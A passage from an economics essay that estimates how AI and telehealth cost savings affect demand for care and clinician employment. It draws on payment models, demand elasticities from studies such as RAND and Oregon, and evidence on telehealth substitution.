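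Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* shows that Medicare claims for AI services rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023, with heart disease the most common reason. Software that only helps a radiologist read faster usually earns no separate fee, so the hospital has to recover its cost by cutting hours or reading more scans.

### Who keeps the saving

The pass-through (φ) of a cost saving depends on how the clinic earns its money. In the earlier example, 100 clinicians provide 320,000 visits a year at $150 each, and AI saves a fifth of their time, which cuts the cost of a visit by $15.

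Under *fee-for-service*, the insurer pays a set amount for each visit. Until it lowers the fee, the clinics keep the $15 and the patient's price doesn't change. But the clinics earn more on each extra visit, so they have a reason to fill the free time by shortening the waiting list or recommending more follow-up appointments. *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain* (Dranove and Garthwaite, 2024) describes a long line of research on how this kind of payment encourages overtreatment. If the clinics can find 25 per cent more visits, all 100 clinicians keep their jobs. A forecaster who looked only at patients would set φ to zero and miss the extra visits.

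If the insurer lowers the fee to $135, a patient who pays a flat $25 per visit sees no change. A patient who pays 20 per cent of the fee pays $27 instead of $30, the same 10 per cent cut that the insurer gets, so φ is one.

With a *fixed budget*, as in many public hospitals, managers decide what happens to the saving. If they spend it all on more care, the clinics' $48 million budget buys about 355,600 visits at $135 each, which take 89 clinicians. This has the same effect as an elasticity of exactly one with full pass-through, and it still eliminates 11 jobs because clinician time is only half the cost of each visit. If the government takes the saving back, the clinics need 80 clinicians.

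Under *per-patient payment*, a clinic receives a fixed sum each year for each patient on its list, however often they come. An extra visit brings in no money, so the clinic keeps the saving as profit unless it has to compete for patients. If the same organisation also pays for hospital care, an extra $135 visit saves money on average when it has more than a one per cent chance of preventing a $13,500 admission. Such visits add work for the clinic's staff and reduce it for the hospital's.

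| How the clinics earn their money | Who gains from the saving | Visits a year | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee stays at $150, no extra patients | Clinics, as profit | 320,000 | 80 |
| Fee stays at $150, extra visits fill the free time | Clinics, and patients who needed the visits | 400,000 | 100 |
| Fee falls to $135, elasticity 0.2, φ = 1 | Insurers and patients | 326,800 | 82 |
| Fixed budget, saving spent on visits | Patients, as more care | 355,600 | 89 |
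| Fixed budget, saving taken back | Taxpayers | 320,000 | 80 |
| Fixed sum per patient | Clinics, as profit | 320,000 | 80 |

Hospitals paid a fixed amount per admission, as American hospitals are by Medicare, keep whatever they save during a stay. These payments lag behind costs by two or three years, according to Saenz and colleagues, so Medicare sometimes adds a temporary payment for new technology, as it did in 2020 for software that detects strokes on CT scans. The software's seller can take part of the saving by raising its price.

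Insurers may struggle to claim the saving quickly. Dranove and Garthwaite describe how commercial insurers once hired firms that used a rule-based program to decide whether to pay for a patient's hospital care. In a survey in the late 1990s, 60 per cent of doctors reported serious problems with outside reviews and limits on their decisions. Many states then exposed insurers to malpractice rules, and by the early 2000s insurers had stopped threatening to withhold payment from doctors who ignored guidelines. Reviews before payment have since become common again. An insurer that refused to pay radiologists for scans that AI can read would probably meet similar resistance. A forecaster should therefore start with a low φ for insurers and patients and raise it over several years, as insurers renegotiate their fees.

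## How much more care people use when it gets cheaper or faster

Even if insurers and clinics pass on the whole saving, clinicians keep their hours only if patients use much more care. AI could increase use of care by lowering the price, shortening the wait, or making treatment worthwhile for people doctors would not have treated before. A forecaster can estimate each effect as a multiplier, such as 1.02 for 2 per cent more visits, and multiply the three together.

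### Lower prices

The usual estimate of 0.2 for the elasticity of demand comes from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. Between 1974 and 1982, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned about 6,000 people to insurance plans. Some plans paid every bill in full, and others charged families 25, 50 or 95 per cent of each bill up to a yearly limit. If people had chosen their own plans, those who expected to be ill would have picked the generous ones, and their extra use of care would have looked like an effect of the plan. Manning, Newhouse and colleagues (1987) found that spending on care was about 45 per cent higher for people with free care than for those on the 95 per cent plan. People with free care also visited a doctor 4.6 times a year, compared with 2.7.

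The figure of 0.2 depends on how researchers summarise these results. Care became free once a family reached its yearly limit, so no single price applied to all the care it used. *Health care demand elasticities by type of service* (Ellis, Martins and Zhu, 2017) reports that a 2013 reanalysis of the same data gave 0.5.

The other famous experiment tested what happens when people gain insurance. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery among uninsured adults on low incomes for the chance to apply for Medicaid. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) found that a year later, winners were about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance than losers. Many winners never enrolled, so the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to find the effect of coverage. For example, if winners averaged half a visit more than losers and the lottery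 had insured a quarter of them, coverage would have added two visits per newly insured person.

NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* reports that people with coverage made 2.7 more office visits a year than the control group's 5.5, an increase of about 50 per cent, and were 30 per cent more likely to be admitted to hospital. They also made about 40 per cent more emergency visits over a year and a half. Researchers had found no change after the first year, and saw this rise only when they examined hospitals' records. Total spending rose by $778 a person, or 25 per cent, in the first year, according to the health policy blog The Incidental Economist.

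Office visits rose by 50 per cent when they became almost free for people who had been paying the full price. A rise that large would keep every clinician busy even if AI saved a third of their time. But if AI cut the cost of a visit by 10 per cent, most patients would see a far smaller drop in price.

Newer estimates distinguish between types of care. Ellis and colleagues used 171 million monthly records of Americans insured through 73 large employers. Many of their plans had a *deductible*, the amount patients must spend each year before the insurer starts to pay, so the price a patient faced fell as the year went on. Patients who fall ill reach the deductible sooner, so the care they use because of illness looks like a response to the lower price. To avoid this problem, they estimated each patient's price from what coworkers in the same plan were paying that month.

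The table applies their estimates to the clinic example, in which AI saves 100 clinicians a fifth of their time and the price falls by 10 per cent.

| Type of care | Elasticity | Extra use | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | 0.04 | 0.4% | 80 |
| CT scans and diagnostic X-rays | 0.15 | 1.6% | 81 |
| Visits to non-specialists | 0.25 | 2.7% | 82 |
| MRI scans | 0.29 | 3.1% | 82 |
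| Visits to specialists | 0.32 | 3.4% | 83 |
| All care, including drugs | 0.44 | 4.7% | 84 |

The overall figure is high partly because spending on drugs, which takes little clinician time, responds strongly to price. Some of the response may also come from patients changing when they get care rather than how much they get, such as by putting off a scan from February to October to save money. But Ellis and colleagues point out that short-run estimates may miss slower changes in the care people use.

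The MRI estimate is less certain than it looks in the table. It rises from 0.29 to 2.21 under a different assumption about what price patients expect to pay. Ellis and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the other method gives implausible results for expensive services that few people use. Even 2.21 might not protect radiologists' jobs, because the fee for reading an MRI scan is only part of its price.

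Most other studies find elasticities between 0.1 and 0.5. Dunn's *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* used differences in the prices that insurers negotiate and again found about 0.2. Although poorer people usually respond more to prices, *How Do Low-Income Enrollees in the Affordable Care Act Marketplaces Respond* (2019) found an elasticity of only 0.1 among low-income Americans who bought subsidised insurance in Utah. Acquatella's *The Demand Elasticity of Health Care Spending for Low-Income Individuals* (2025) found the same pattern in the RAND data and explains it by the many poorer people who use no care, whatever share of the bill they would have to pay. Demand may have become more responsive since the 1970s because patients now pay more of their bills, as Cutler and Klarnet (2026) note in a review of health spending.

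The break-even elasticity in the clinic example was about 2.1, more than four times the highest of these estimates. Even if clinician time were the whole price and patients received the whole saving, an elasticity of 0.5 would leave work for only 89 of the 100 clinicians, so lower prices alone will rarely save clinical jobs. A forecaster who needs one number can use 0.2 and test 0.5 as a high case.

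Use may rise more than usual when care becomes free. *Free for Children?* compares more than 5,000 differences in child health subsidies between Japanese municipalities and age groups. Children's use of care generally responded less to price than adults' does, but going from free care to a small charge had a much larger effect than the same change at a higher price. A free AI consultation could therefore attract more patients than an elasticity of 0.2 implies, though clinicians would gain work only from the patients it referred. In Japan, the extra visits were mostly of low value and did not improve children's health.

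### Shorter waits

England's National Health Service (NHS) charges nothing for surgery, so the wait is the main deterrent. Martin and Smith (1999), in *Rationing by waiting lists*, estimated that cutting the wait for routine surgery by 10 per cent raised demand by about 2 per cent, the same elasticity as for price in the RAND experiment.

But AI could cut waits by far more than it cuts prices. With an elasticity of 0.2, waits would have to fall by two thirds to attract 25 per cent more patients, the increase needed to offset a time saving of a fifth. In the 15 American cities where the average wait is 31 days, that means a wait of about 10 days. This may be achievable, but only once, because a wait of a day or two can't fall much further. A forecaster who has already counted the patients on a waiting list as a backlog would be counting them twice by including them here.

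The most popular example is the move from film to digital imaging. Hospitals used to print scans on film, which staff carried between departments. From the 1990s, they replaced film with a *picture archiving and communication system* (PACS), which stores scans and sends them to any screen. Works in Progress reports that the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for those admitted. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent, and no radiologists lost their jobs. If faster reports caused all of that growth, the elasticity with respect to waiting would be about 0.7.

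Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT within a year of the switch. Mousa places the study at Vancouver General Hospital, but the figures match those of a team led by Luigi Lepanto of the University of Montreal Hospital. The team measured productivity as scans read per full-time radiologist, which rises when doctors order more scans as well as when radiologists read faster. New scanners probably contributed too. In an earlier version of the results, *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation* (2005), Lepanto, Paré and colleagues put the gain for CT at 46 per cent and noted that it coincided with the arrival of multi-slice scanners, which take many images at once.

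According to Ridley's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times*, the monthly workload at a London teaching hospital rose by 30 per cent between 2002 and 2006, from 11,531 examinations to 15,057, while the number of radiologists rose only from 32 to 37. At the old rate of 337 reports a month each, the hospital would have needed about 45. If the workload would have grown as much without the digital imaging system (PACS), the system displaced about eight radiologists' jobs even though headcount rose by five. The hospital also cut its clerical staff from 35 to 27 because there was less film to handle.

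It is harder to establish whether digital imaging caused the extra scans. Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of filmless imaging on the utilization of radiologic services*, found that scans per outpatient visit at the Baltimore Veterans Affairs hospital rose by 21 per cent between 1993 and 1996. They rose by 1 per cent at a similar hospital in Philadelphia and fell by 19 per cent at veterans' hospitals nationally. Scans per inpatient day in Baltimore rose by 82 per cent, but shorter stays would raise that figure even if each patient had the same number of scans. A 21 per cent rise in use would offset a saving of about 17 per cent in the time each scan takes. This is good evidence that faster imaging can increase use, but it comes from only one hospital.

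Collin, Reeves and colleagues (2008), in *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, compared an English NHS hospital group that installed a digital system with three that had little or none. After the switch, doctors ordered fewer inpatient CT scans than the trend elsewhere predicted and more outpatient ones, but outpatient scans rose about as sharply in one group that had not switched. Patients also had fewer repeat X-rays, probably because doctors could find the old ones. Faster access to information can reduce demand as well as increase it, and AI that summarises a patient's earlier tests could do the same.

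Financial incentives also helped drive the growth of imaging in the United States. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that scans in doctors' own offices rose from 58 to 64 per cent of Medicare's imaging spending between 2000 and 2006. In 2006, spending on these scans ranged from $62 per patient in Vermont to $472 in Florida, a gap that differences in illness are unlikely to explain. According to Health Imaging's *California Study*, MRI use in the state rose by about 50 per cent in four years, and scans by doctors with a financial interest in the scanner rose by up to 374 per cent in some groups of patients.

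Profit also explains only part of the growth in scanning. A health maintenance organisation (HMO) is an insurer that covers care mainly within its own network, and its doctors often earn nothing extra from ordering a scan. TCTMD's *Dramatic Increase Seen Nationwide in Advanced Imaging, Radiation Exposure* reports that CT scans in HMOs rose from 52 to 149 per 1,000 members between 1996 and 2010, and MRI scans from 17 to 65. Among older members, growth was only modestly slower than in Medicare, which pays for each scan. Better scanners and new medical uses probably account for much of the growth the two groups shared.

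Growth in imaging later slowed, then reversed. Medicare patients' use of CT grew by 14.3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005 but by only 1.4 per cent in 2009, AuntMinnie reports, partly because insurers began to require approval before a scan. By 2016, imaging rates had fallen back to about their 2003 level, according to AuntMinnie's *New study confirms stabilization of imaging use*. Reports were still just as fast, because hospitals had kept their digital systems. Elasticities estimated during the boom therefore overstate the lasting effect of speed, and an elasticity of 0.7 is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

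### New uses

Greater speed and lower cost can also make a service suitable for patients who would otherwise have gone without it. Until the early 2000s, doctors ordered whole-body CT scans only for exceptional injuries, but now they commonly order them after serious accidents. Khullar's examples of cataract surgery and joint replacement also show this effect, although the clearest figures are for gallbladder surgery.

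Surgeons used to remove gallbladders through a long cut in the abdomen, which kept patients off work for weeks. Around 1990 they began using a few small holes instead. Legorreta, Silber and colleagues followed members of a large HMO from 1988 to 1992 (*Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, 1993). The cost per operation fell by 25 per cent, but the number of operations rose by 59 per cent, from 1.35 to 2.15 per 1,000 members, so total spending on gallbladder removal rose by 11 per cent. Surgeons' total hours on these operations would have fallen only if each one took over 37 per cent less of their time, and early keyhole operations often took longer than open ones.

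Cheaper surgery explains little of this rise, since HMO members paid only a small part of the bill. They gained a shorter hospital stay, less pain and an earlier return to work. Many people with gallstones have mild symptoms, and these improvements made the operation worth the trouble for them.

Cataract surgery grew much more over a longer period. Keenan, Rosen and colleagues (2007), in *Time trends and geographical variation in cataract surgery rates in England*, found that the rate rose from 62 operations per 100,000 people in 1968 to 173 in 1989 and 637 in 2004. If an operation took an hour at the start and 20 minutes at the end, surgeons' total hours would still have more than tripled. Much of the growth came from people with milder cataracts choosing surgery as results improved. Surgeons began to implant an artificial lens, which spared patients thick glasses, and to send them home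 the same day instead of after about a week. Insurers eventually took some of the saving from faster surgery. In 2020 Medicare cut the clinician-work part of the surgeon's fee for a standard operation by about 14 per cent after reviewing how much time it took.

Growth in a service can create more work for some occupations than for others, as knee replacement shows. Cram, Lu and colleagues (2012), in *Total Knee Arthroplasty Volume, Utilization, and Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, found that first-time knee replacements doubled between 1991 and 2010, from 31 to 62 per 10,000 people on Medicare. Over roughly the same period, the average hospital stay fell from 7.9 days to 3.5. Surgeons therefore had more work, but ward days per person on Medicare fell by about 12 per cent. Total ward days rose slightly because the number of older Americans also grew. Without that growth, ward nurses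 would have had less work.

All these operations became easier on the patient as well as cheaper. Software that drafts a scan report saves the radiologist time but doesn't make the scan or the treatment after it less unpleasant. The history of these operations is therefore a better guide to AI that changes treatment, for example by finding a tumour early enough for a small operation, than to AI that speeds up paperwork.

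Suppose AI lowers prices and cuts the wait by a third in the running example of 100 clinicians. Lower prices bring 2 per cent more patients, and the shorter wait brings 8 per cent more at an elasticity of 0.2. The clinics then need about 89 clinicians, or 97 if new uses add another 10 per cent. The new uses matter most in this forecast and are the hardest to estimate. A forecaster can at least set a ceiling by counting the people who have the condition, could benefit from treatment and now go without it.

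### Care that doctors recommend to keep busy

If AI frees clinicians' time, some may fill it by recommending more care, an effect called supplier-induced demand. In the classic study of this effect, *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations* (1978), the economist Victor Fuchs compared areas of the United States and found that 10 per cent more surgeons per person led to about 3 per cent more operations. Because surgeons might settle where more people need surgery, he predicted their numbers from features that make a place attractive to live in, such as its hotel trade. AI that saves a fifth of surgeons' time adds as much capacity as 25 per cent more surgeons. On Fuchs's estimate, this would lead to about 7 per cent more operations, leaving work for 86 surgeons in every 100.

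*Physician-induced demand for childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) applied the same method to obstetricians and found that having more of them appeared to cause more births. That is implausible, so some of the effect the method attributes to doctors probably comes from other differences between places.

*Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1996) found better evidence in the fall in the American birth rate between 1970 and 1982, which cut obstetricians' income for reasons outside their control. Caesarean sections, which paid more than normal births, increased most in the states where births fell most. The effect explains only part of the national rise in caesareans, but it comes from doctors who were losing work, as clinicians might be if AI took over some of theirs.

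If AI finds more disease, the distinction between induced and supplier-induced demand affects the forecast. A scan that reveals a real but tiny nodule leads to follow-up scans and perhaps a biopsy, even if nobody profits from them. This induced demand creates clinical work whether or not patients benefit, as the extra biopsies after computer-aided mammography did.

If AI companies are paid per service, supplier-induced demand becomes the bigger concern, because the company has a reason to recommend more of what it sells. But the AI would provide most of the extra service itself. Suppose a company persuades 1,000 more people to have an AI skin check, and the AI refers 5 per cent of them to dermatologists for half-hour appointments. The dermatologists gain 25 hours of work. If the AI also takes over 300 checks that dermatologists used to do in 10 minutes each, they lose 50 hours, so they have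 25 fewer hours of work overall even though use has risen sharply.

### When the extra work goes to somebody else

To treat a blocked coronary artery, heart surgeons open the chest and sew in a vessel that carries blood around the blockage, an operation called a bypass. Cardiologists, who are not surgeons, can instead push a thin tube through an artery and open the blockage with a small metal mesh called a stent. American hospitals adopted stents widely from the mid-1990s. *Coronary Revascularization Trends in the United States* (Epstein, Polsky and colleagues, 2011) reports that between 2001 and 2008 the rate of bypass surgery fell by 38 per cent, from 1,742 to 1,081 operations per million adults a year, while the rate of stenting and related procedures barely changed.

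Easier treatment had greatly increased the number of patients who had their arteries opened, but most of them went to cardiologists rather than surgeons. In *Shortage of Cardiothoracic Surgeons Is Likely by 2020*, Grover, Gorman and colleagues (2009) reported that the number of active heart and chest surgeons had fallen for the first time in 20 years. They projected a further fall of 21 per cent by 2025, because surgeons were retiring and fewer young doctors were entering the specialty. They expected an ageing population to need more surgeons, and forecast a shortage even if bypass surgery disappeared. Trainees seem to have overreacted to the decline in bypass surgery, given how much other work the specialty had.

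*Cytotechnologists*, the laboratory staff who check cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells that might turn into cancer, had less other work to turn to. In 2003 the FDA approved an imaging system that picks out 22 areas of each slide for a person to examine. If those look normal, the person need not look at the rest. American rules limit a cytotechnologist to 100 slides a day, but a slide read this way counts as half, so the limit for these slides became 200.

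A different test then removed the need to read most slides. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancers, and a machine can detect it without anybody looking at cells. When laboratories test for the virus first, staff read slides only from women who have it. In an English pilot, about one sample in eight was positive (Rebolj, Rimmer and colleagues, 2019, *Primary cervical screening with high risk human papillomavirus testing*), so a laboratory would read nearly 90 per cent fewer slides. England adopted this method nationally in 2019 and went from more than 40 screening laboratories to eight.

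Demand could not make up the difference. Screening is free in England, and the health service decides whom to invite and how often, so a cheaper test does not bring in more women. The better test reduced demand, because a woman without the virus can safely wait longer for her next one. In 2025 England extended the interval from three years to five for women aged 25 to 49 who test negative, which cuts their routine tests by 40 per cent.

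Breast screening also works by invitation, so AI that reads mammograms faster will not bring in many more women. Radiologists who lose that work can move to reading CT and MRI scans, which are backlogged at many hospitals. Cytotechnologists whose job was mostly reading smears had no comparable work to move to.

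## Telehealth: whether easier access added visits

Telehealth is care that a clinician gives at a distance, by video, phone or message. It is a good test of induced demand, the extra use that easier access brings. A video visit saves the patient a journey and often a wait, but it still takes a clinician's time. The clinician hours saved per service (*m*) are therefore close to zero, so any extra visits would increase clinicians' work almost in proportion.

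Telehealth and AI also reduce different parts of the cost of a visit. For a common office visit, roughly half of Medicare's fee covers the physician's time and half covers rent, staff and equipment, according to the Harvard physician Ateev Mehrotra's US Senate testimony, *Next Steps in Telehealth Payment and Regulatory Policy* (2023). A video visit needs less space, staff and equipment, and in 2023 Medicare paid about 25 per cent less for one. AI would mainly reduce the physician's time.

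Before March 2020, Medicare paid for telehealth only in limited circumstances. The government relaxed the rules when the pandemic began. The number of people in traditional Medicare who used telehealth rose from 239,000 in 2019 to 14.2 million in 2020, according to MedPAC (2023), which advises Congress on the programme. The number fell to 9.7 million in 2021. By late 2023 telehealth made up about 5 per cent of Medicare's outpatient visits.

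### Doctors on an app

The early evidence comes from companies that connect patients with a doctor they have usually never met, mostly for minor illnesses. In a study of more than 300,000 privately insured Americans from 2011 to 2013, Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017) estimated that 12 per cent of these telehealth visits for acute respiratory illnesses replaced a visit to another provider and 88 per cent were new. Yearly spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per user.

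Spending rose even though each telehealth visit was cheap. In 2017 one large insurer typically paid $40 for a telehealth visit and $87 for a primary care visit (Cuellar, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2022, *Outpatient Care Among Users and Nonusers of Direct-to-Patient Telehealth*). At those prices, 100 telehealth visits cost $4,000 and save only $1,044 if they replace 12 primary care visits. They would have to replace 46 primary care visits to pay for themselves, or fewer if some patients would otherwise have gone to an emergency department, where a visit cost $812.

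The 88 per cent figure is probably close to the top of the range. Many people with a cold never see a doctor, so a convenient service can attract many of them. Patients who need regular heart failure checks already have appointments, and video mostly changes where those appointments take place.

In a study by Cuellar and colleagues, telehealth users had fewer in-person visits than non-users but at least as many visits in total. The study compared 20,571 telehealth users with 639,975 non-users who had the same kinds of illness (respiratory infections, urinary problems and eye disorders). After adjustment for age, health and other differences, users averaged 0.33 in-person visits a year and non-users 1.33. But everyone in the sample had at least one visit for one of these illnesses, so non-users must have had theirs in person, while users could have had theirs online. Each user had at least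 one telehealth visit, which brings their average to 1.33 visits or more. The study shows that many users got all their care online, but it can't show how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

Stockholm, which has a tax-funded system with different payment rules, gives a better comparison. In 2018 residents could see a doctor at a local health centre, often after a long wait, or almost immediately through a phone app. The app cost 250 kronor (about €25) and the health centre 200, so patients did not choose the app to save on the fee. The authorities paid the app companies for each consultation, while the health centres got most of their money as a fixed sum per registered patient.

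Dahlgren, Spånberg and colleagues (2023), in *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption*, matched 50,430 app users with 98,914 people who had seen a doctor only in person. The two groups were alike in age, sex, education, chronic illness and diagnosis. Over the next six months, app users averaged about 1.10 further consultations, 14 per cent more than the 0.96 predicted from the other group's pattern.

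Nearly two thirds of the increase came in the first month. Some patients probably needed a physical examination that the app doctor couldn't give, and the companies earned more from each follow-up. The estimates imply that roughly 85 of the 135 extra consultations per 1,000 users took place in person, so app use also added work for the health centres. App users with skin conditions kept having more consultations for months, while for urinary and similar problems the two groups did not differ reliably.

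The 14 per cent applies only to app users, about 7 per cent of the patients in the data, so it amounts to roughly 1 per cent more follow-up consultations overall. Everyone in the study had already had one consultation, so the figure excludes any first consultations that happened only because the app existed.

### Who chose these services

People who used telehealth before the pandemic were healthier than other patients. In Stockholm, 1 per cent of app users were 65 or older, compared with 27 per cent of in-person patients, and 83 per cent had no chronic disease, compared with 60 per cent. In the American insurer's data, 30 per cent of telehealth users had visited a primary care doctor the year before, compared with 43 per cent of non-users. Users were also more likely to have a high deductible (58 per cent compared with 44), which gave them a reason to prefer a $40 visit.

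This selection can bias a comparison in either direction. Healthy people need fewer follow-ups, which makes telehealth look as if it replaces other care. People who contact a doctor as soon as they feel ill would use more care with or without an app, which makes telehealth look as if it adds visits. The Stockholm users' consultations were already rising slightly faster than those of the matched group before the study's starting point. Such biases may partly explain why estimates varied widely. *The Current State of Telehealth Evidence* (2018), a review in Health Affairs, cites studies in which these services replaced in-person care from 12 to 85 per cent of the time.

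### After 2020

Telehealth became widely available during the pandemic, but some clinics used it far more than others. Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality, 2019–22*, compared Medicare patients of different health systems. In 2020, telehealth made up 26.8 per cent of visits in the quarter of systems that used it most and 9.5 per cent in the quarter that used it least. By 2021–22, patients of the heavy users had 2.2 per cent more visits, 2.7 per cent fewer emergency visits and 1.6 per cent higher spending than expected from the comparison. Mehrotra, who worked on the study, reports that 83 per cent of the telehealth visits replaced visits in person. An analysis for MedPAC similarly found 3 per cent more clinical encounters in areas that used more telehealth.

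The broadest study, *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026), followed 3.04 million adults with private insurance, Medicare or Medicaid. Across 306 hospital regions, it compared the fifth that used telehealth most in 2020, where it made up 40.7 per cent of visits, with the fifth that used it least, where it made up 2.5 per cent. From 2019 to 2021–23, visits in the high-use regions fell by 2.4 per cent and spending by 0.5 per cent relative to the low-use regions, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Mafi concluded that telehealth has so far mostly replaced in-person visits and done little to expand care.

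The result is imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from 8.1 per cent fewer visits to 3.6 per cent more, a range that includes the 2 to 3 per cent increases in the Medicare studies. For spending, the range runs from 13 per cent lower to 14 per cent higher. The regions also differed in ways other than telehealth use. More than half the patients in the low-use regions lived in rural areas, compared with 5 per cent in the high-use regions, which were mostly in the Northeast and West. The pandemic may also have affected the two groups of regions differently.

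Mafi and colleagues checked for this by comparing spending on injuries, which telehealth should not affect because injuries such as broken legs have to be treated in person. Spending on injuries grew 9 per cent more in the high-use regions. That gap could also be due to chance, but a method that produces a gap this large where there should be none could easily miss a change of 2 or 3 per cent.

Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan compared medical specialties instead of regions in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*, using 539 million Medicare visits between January 2019 and June 2024. After the pandemic began, telehealth made up 43.8 per cent of visits in mental health, 9.1 per cent in a middle group of primary care and a range of other specialties, and 5.3 per cent in a third group that included orthopaedics and eye care. Visits fell in all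 three groups, by 18, 17 and 14 per cent respectively. After adjusting for differences between counties' populations, Lee and colleagues estimated that mental health had 9 per cent fewer visits, and the middle group 4 per cent fewer, than if they had followed the trend in the group that used telehealth least.

This is good evidence against a surge in visits, but weak evidence that telehealth reduced them, because psychiatry and orthopaedics differ in much more than their use of video. Gavin (2026), in *With telehealth coverage on the brink*, notes that the data leave out patients who paid for their own mental health care. If psychiatrists switched from Medicare patients to self-paying ones, their recorded visits would fall even if they worked as much as before.

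A 2 or 3 per cent increase in visits would have little effect on a forecast of jobs. It would roughly offset the time that AI scribes save.

### The dispute over substitution

The *substitution rate* is the share of telehealth visits that replace other visits. Lawmakers care about it because it largely determines what telehealth costs Medicare. At a rate of 30 per cent, 700 of every 1,000 telehealth visits are additional, and at 74 per cent, 260 are.

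The higher figure, 74 per cent, comes from the American Telemedicine Association, which has an interest in showing that telehealth is cheap to cover. Baker's *Multi-System Analysis* (2025), written for the association, used data from nine health systems with 1.67 million Medicare patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *9 health systems* contrasts the 74 per cent with a 30 per cent figure from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed laws would cost. Baker gives the CBO's assumption as 30 to 50 per cent. In 2015 the CBO called the effect on federal spending difficult to predict, according to the Benton Institute's *CBO Responds to Questions About Telemedicine*. Lobbyists told Inside Health Policy that the CBO's lower cost estimate for a later two-year extension might mean it now treats some telehealth as a replacement for other care.

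Baker estimates the substitution rate, the share of telehealth visits that replaced in-person ones, by dividing the change in total visits by the number of telehealth visits added and subtracting the result from one. Suppose patients averaged 10 visits a year before the pandemic and 10.25 afterwards, including one by video. The formula gives a substitution rate of 75 per cent, but it assumes that patients would still have had 10 visits without telehealth. If a shortage of doctors would have cut the number to 9.5, telehealth added 0.75 visits and the true rate is 25 per cent. A fall of that size is plausible, since Lee and colleagues found that visits fell 14 per cent even in specialties that barely used telehealth. Finding the true rate requires a comparison group, which Baker's analysis lacks.

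The rates for individual health systems ranged from 30 to 320 per cent. Taken literally, a rate of 320 per cent means that each video visit replaced more than three in-person visits, which is possible if it saved a patient several trips to a distant specialist. In-person visits could also have fallen for other reasons. The estimate of 83 per cent from Nakamoto and colleagues is more credible because they compared heavy users of telehealth with light users over the same years. It is also higher than Baker's, so the association may be roughly right despite its method.

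### Full appointment books

The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of care. A one-off consultation for a cold can easily be an extra visit, while a video check-up with a patient's own doctor usually replaces one in the clinic. Dahlgren and colleagues cite a study by McGrail and co-authors in which telehealth was more closely tied to patients' regular care, and patients who used it had lower costs than similar patients who didn't.

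Another reason is the supply of clinicians. If a doctor has sixteen half-hour appointments a day and all of them are full, video makes the appointments easier to attend but doesn't create a seventeenth. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why visits didn't rise. App companies are less constrained because they can use doctors with free time anywhere in the country. Use rose most where outside companies supplied the doctors:

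| Study | Who supplied the clinicians | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Outside companies | 88% of telehealth visits were new |
| Dahlgren and colleagues | Outside companies | 14% more follow-up consultations among users |
| Nakamoto and colleagues | The patients' own health systems | 2.2% more visits |
| Mafi and colleagues | Mostly existing clinics | No clear change |
| Lee and colleagues | Existing Medicare specialists | 4 to 9% fewer visits, relative to the change in low-telehealth specialties |

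The pattern fits the supply explanation but doesn't prove it, because the app companies also treated milder illnesses and younger patients. Mehrotra also suggests that patients may not have wanted more visits, since many worry about the quality of video care and prefer to see a doctor in person.

*Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location* also favours the supply explanation. It found that the specialists who used telehealth most began to treat people from further away. The share of their visits from patients living at least 20 miles away rose from 13.1 per cent in December 2018 to 18.2 per cent five years later. Among the specialists who used telehealth least, that share rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Telehealth therefore seems to have changed who got appointments more than how many there were.

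Patients can also ask for care by message, without an appointment. Mehrotra reports that across more than 300 health systems, patients sent 57 per cent more messages a day asking for medical advice during the pandemic. Primary care doctors in particular spent evenings answering them, mostly without pay. Lee and colleagues counted only visits, so their data leave out this work. The pandemic caused some of the increase, but the rise still suggests that patients will ask for much more care when the number of appointments doesn't limit them.

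### What telehealth can tell a forecaster about AI

In these studies, telehealth removed the journey and much of the wait, but visits hardly changed. That doesn't necessarily mean that AI won't increase the use of care, or that making care more convenient will create too little new work to replace the hours AI saves.

The argument fails if AI also loosens the limit on clinicians' time. In the clinic example, 100 clinicians can provide 320,000 half-hour visits a year. Suppose patients want 368,000. If the clinics introduce video, the total stays at 320,000, and a researcher might conclude that patients already had all the care they wanted. If AI then cuts each visit to 24 minutes, the same clinicians could provide 400,000 visits, and patients would get the 48,000 they had been missing. The clinics would need 92 clinicians, compared with 80 if patients had wanted only 320,000 visits. If easier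 access had also raised demand to 400,000, the clinics would need all 100.

Flat visits after telehealth are therefore compatible with large unmet demand, but they aren't evidence of it. A forecaster needs separate evidence of rationed care, such as waiting lists. Telehealth is a better guide to the effects of AI that makes care easier to reach without saving clinicians' time, such as software that answers the phone and books appointments. Where clinicians are already fully booked, that kind of AI should affect the number of visits about as little as video did.

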